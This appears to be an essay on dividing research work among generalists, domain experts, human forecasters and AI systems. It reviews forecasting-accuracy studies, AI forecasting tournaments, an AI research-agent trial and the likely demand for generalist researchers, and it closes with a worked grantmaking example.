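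But specialists often disagree, as Carlsmith's experts on the brain did, and few have an overview of several fields. The vet can't say whether the grant would do more good if it were spent on fish, so someone still has to make that comparison and work out which expert disagreements affect the decision.

Both arguments are sound, and together they suggest that specialists should supply facts and mechanisms while a generalist makes the comparison. It is less clear who should estimate probabilities.

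### Top forecasters against experts

The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) found strong support for the claim that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models. It found surprisingly little for the popular claim that they predict events better than experts, even intelligence analysts with classified information. A version for policymakers, the Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters?*, concludes that the best forecasters seem slightly better than experts, without the huge advantage often claimed.

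The best-known figure for superforecasters' accuracy, a 30% lead over American intelligence analysts, comes from a 2013–14 forecasting competition. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts also chose which questions to answer, so some may have been working outside their specialism.

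Comparing groups matters because averaging forecasts improves accuracy by itself. Suppose two people give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which scores 0.0625. A group whose forecasts are combined well can therefore beat an equally skilled group whose forecasts are combined badly.

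More recent studies also found only small differences in accuracy between experts and other forecasters. In the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other people. On average, forecasters overestimated the treatments' effects, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which treatments would work best.

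For a short-term forecast, then, an employer has little reason to pay extra for a specialist's credentials. But top forecasters are hard to find too. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) note that identifying an elite group involves thousands of people answering hundreds of questions over several years. These comparisons also measure only predictions, not whether the vet would have noticed a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

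### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

In 2019 a group of forecasting enthusiasts tried using forecasters to extend the reach of one generalist researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand. She was known for checking the factual claims in books. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how the experiment worked:

1. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as that Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. She spent three minutes on each and recorded a first guess at how likely it was to be true.
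2. Nineteen forecasters, recruited largely through effective altruism events and forecasting platforms, predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim.
3. She then researched eight of the ten, chosen at random, in six hours.

The forecasters didn't know which claims she would check, so they had a reason to put effort into all of them. In principle, they could predict her conclusions on a hundred claims while she checked only ten, although the organisers would have to raise the rewards in proportion.

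The forecasters' combined prediction was about as good as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's three-minute guesses were far worse, roughly like giving that event a 5% chance. A second group, made up of paid online workers with no forecasting background, did about as badly as she did.

The forecasters cost 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. The companion post, *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, calculates that each dollar spent on them bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her. These figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 88% as much information as her research (1.2 × 0.73).

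Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. If two of the 19 forecasters had supplied half of the group's information at an equal share of its cost, the calculation would look much better:

- Information: 0.88 ÷ 2 = 0.44 of what Van Nostrand supplied
- Cost: 1.2 × 2 ÷ 19 = 0.13 of what she cost
- Information per dollar: 0.44 ÷ 0.13 = about 3.4 times hers

This is optimistic, because the person who usually answered first was also one of the best forecasters. The early predictions may also have helped mainly by making her overconfident guesses less certain.

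The cost estimate depends heavily on the value of people's time. The organisers assumed an average of 30 minutes per forecaster per claim. If all 19 forecasters answered every claim, they spent a total of nine and a half hours on each one, compared with Van Nostrand's 45 minutes. In that case, they could cost only 20% more than she did because the organisers valued an hour of her time at roughly ten times an hour of a forecaster's. The estimate also leaves out the organisers' own work.

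The organisers called the project an exploration, and it had no proper controls. They added the online workers afterwards, and those workers didn't know whose judgement they were predicting. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but not their probabilities, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict. The experiment also measured agreement with her, so if she misjudged a claim, a forecaster who predicted the mistake scored well.

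The method may also work least well in the most important cases. The organisers imagine a venture capitalist who asks a crowd which start-ups to back. The crowd always says no and is right 99 times out of 100, but the one company it misses would have earned more than all the rest. A grantmaker who used forecasters to screen unusual proposals could make the same mistake, and an average accuracy score wouldn't reveal it.

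### AI forecasters

Forecasts are now much cheaper than in 2019. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecasting tournament had hundreds of entrants, and AI systems also came second and fifth.

Luck can strongly affect the result of one tournament, so Metaculus's repeated comparisons of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems are more informative. Both teams answer the same questions. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the whole series.

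| Period | AI team's score against professionals | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

AI systems had nearly closed the gap with the professionals by 2026, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system that summer. The choice of systems also matters, since the ten best systems nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

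The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using the institute's own ongoing test. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so they weren't forecasting alongside the AI systems. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

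*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and that forecasters see the market price before they answer. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. Some AI companies report large trading profits, which suggests that their systems can beat some markets, but traders who lost money are less likely to appear in the news. A researcher should therefore look for a market price first, and consult an AI forecaster when there isn't one.

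A typical AI forecasting system has several language models search for evidence and make separate forecasts, and then combines the forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that the 15 best systems in one tournament in late 2025 spent about $1.40 per question. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The systems make some mistakes that a person can catch quickly, such as treating an open question as already settled. One system lost 80 points on a single question because of an error with units.

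Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of a paid forecasting system made by the company FutureSearch. The blogger wanted to know the chances of a project, started by some philanthropists, to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked the system whether the American rate of these infections would halve by 2040, and five minutes later it gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, people may not bother with a daily nasal spray, and the United States doesn't routinely measure how many colds people catch.

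The answer is useful, but a funder would need to know more. The 7% doesn't cover a 20% fall in colds, which might be enough to justify the project's budget. The explanation also describes halving colds as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so a funder who expects AI to speed up medicine would want to know how much the forecast allows for that. In December 2026 Metaculus released a similar tool, Autocast, which forecasts almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania asked it whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. Nobody can score that forecast soon enough to learn from it whether to trust the tool.

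Generalist researchers often need kinds of forecast for which the evidence is weaker. A funder, for example, wants to know what will happen if it makes a grant. The Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions in about 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Its researchers told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters.

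Even an accurate conditional forecast may not measure a grant's effect. Suppose 80% of the restaurant chains that campaigners target go cage-free, compared with 40% of the others. The difference is 40 percentage points, but if campaigners choose chains that were about to switch anyway, the campaign's effect could be 10 points or none.

Forecasters are also weak on AI progress, the subject many longtermist organisations care about most. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. By late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and a human collaborator had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Events given a 5% chance should sometimes happen, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

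### AI researchers

A forecast is only one part of a research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as they would a conference submission.

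The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with very little help. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main failures were in deciding what to do. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have been conclusive, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems for reviews and got a lot of sound criticism, but mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviews contained many of the human graders' objections, but listed the most damaging ones beside minor complaints, and the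 agents gave them all about equal weight.

One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. A grader objected to this, and a careful generalist could have done the same without knowing the field. The grader also thought the paper added almost nothing to two earlier ones, which only someone who knew the literature was likely to notice.

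The literature reviews impressed both graders, which is some evidence that AI can already do this part of a generalist's work. But the agents' final papers engaged with the literature only shallowly, citing 16 and 36 works where the originals cited 52 and 69. Neither project involved a policy or strategy recommendation, where the evidence is more scattered and an agent can't run an experiment to check its answer.

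Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions. Both models are now out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, although Zvi, in *AI #197*, found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful than its predecessors.

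The same weaknesses may not last. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

### Two predictions about demand

If AI systems can find the studies, make the estimates and write the draft, organisations may need fewer generalist researchers. Dan Schwarz, a co-founder of FutureSearch, takes a similar view of forecasters. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, he says that his company's own superforecaster is "not secure in his job" in the medium term. The argument also applies to generalists, who spend much of their week on synthesis and estimation.

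Others expect human judgement to remain valuable. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, but he thinks the real challenge may be working out how to use the forecasts. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 also expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable. Schwarz sells AI forecasts and Good Judgment sells human ones, so both have a financial interest in the question.

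Both predictions may be right, but about different parts of the job. Suppose a project takes 30 hours of reading, calculating and drafting, and 10 hours of choosing the question and checking the work. Suppose also that AI cuts the 30 hours to 5 but adds 5 hours of checking.

| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, calculating and drafting | 30 hours | 5 hours |
| Choosing the question and checking | 10 hours | 15 hours |
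| Total per project | 40 hours | 20 hours |

An organisation with the same number of questions would need half as many researcher hours. If the time saved led it to ask twice as many questions, its total hours would return to their previous level, but the hours spent on choosing and checking would triple. A junior researcher who mostly summarises papers would be worse off in either case, and might also lose the work through which people learn to check.

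For now, the agents' results support the second prediction, because the agents failed mainly at choosing and checking. But that could change quickly. AI reviewers already find many of the right objections, and if they can learn to tell good research from bad, developers could use their judgments to train agents. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether AI reviewers can make that distinction, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

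Hiring data could show which prediction is right, but the number of vacancies alone would be misleading. If fortunes made in AI greatly increase the money available for grants, organisations may hire more researchers even if each one does the work of two.

| What to measure each year | If AI replaces generalists | If judgement becomes scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Research posts per $100 million granted | fall at every level | fall for juniors, hold or rise for seniors |
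| Senior pay relative to junior pay | little change | rises |
| Time taken to fill a senior post | falls | rises |

In Forethought's 2025 advertisement, the midpoint of the senior salary range was about 1.5 times that of the junior range, which gives a starting point for the second row. One employer's figures could change for many reasons, so several employers would have to publish theirs. They would also need to count generalist staff separately.

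### One project, divided

Suppose a funder has a month to decide whether to renew a $2 million grant for cage-free campaigns or spend the money on fish welfare. A generalist leads the project and could divide it like this:

| Part | Who does it | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which options to compare and what would change the decision | generalist and director | depends on the funder's aims | a colleague lists options before seeing theirs |
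| Find and summarise the studies | AI system | fast, cheap and good at searching | a poultry scientist names five papers it should have found |
| Estimate whether ten large companies will keep their pledges by 2028 | two AI forecasters | precise, short-term questions | compare their reasons now and score them in 2028 |
| Judge whether the companies would have switched anyway | generalist, by interviewing egg buyers | causal, and much of the evidence is private | also interview buyers at companies that no campaign targeted |
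| Estimate how much better hens live outside cages | two animal welfare scientists, separately | needs knowledge of injuries and behaviour | compare their reasons as well as their numbers |
| Compare hens with fish and make the recommendation | generalist | crosses fields and involves a moral judgement | an outside critic looks for the assumption most likely to reverse it |

If the generalist works 60 hours at $75 an hour, the three scientists work a total of 12 hours at $150 an hour, and the AI systems cost $200, the project costs $6,500, or about 0.3% of the grant.

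The AI summary is cheap, but it needs a lot of checking. Suppose it contains 60 factual claims and three are wrong. If the generalist traces ten claims at random to their sources, she has only a 43% chance of finding at least one error. Tracing 30 raises the chance to 88% but could take two days. She should first trace every claim that the recommendation depends on, then sample from the rest. If she finds an error in the sample, she should assume there are others and check more.

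The two scientists may well disagree. If one thinks cage-free housing improves a hen's life three times as much as the other does, the generalist runs the estimate once with each figure. If helping hens looks better than helping fish both times, she can report the disagreement and move on. If helping fish looks better with the lower figure, she should bring the scientists together and ask what each has seen that the other hasn't.
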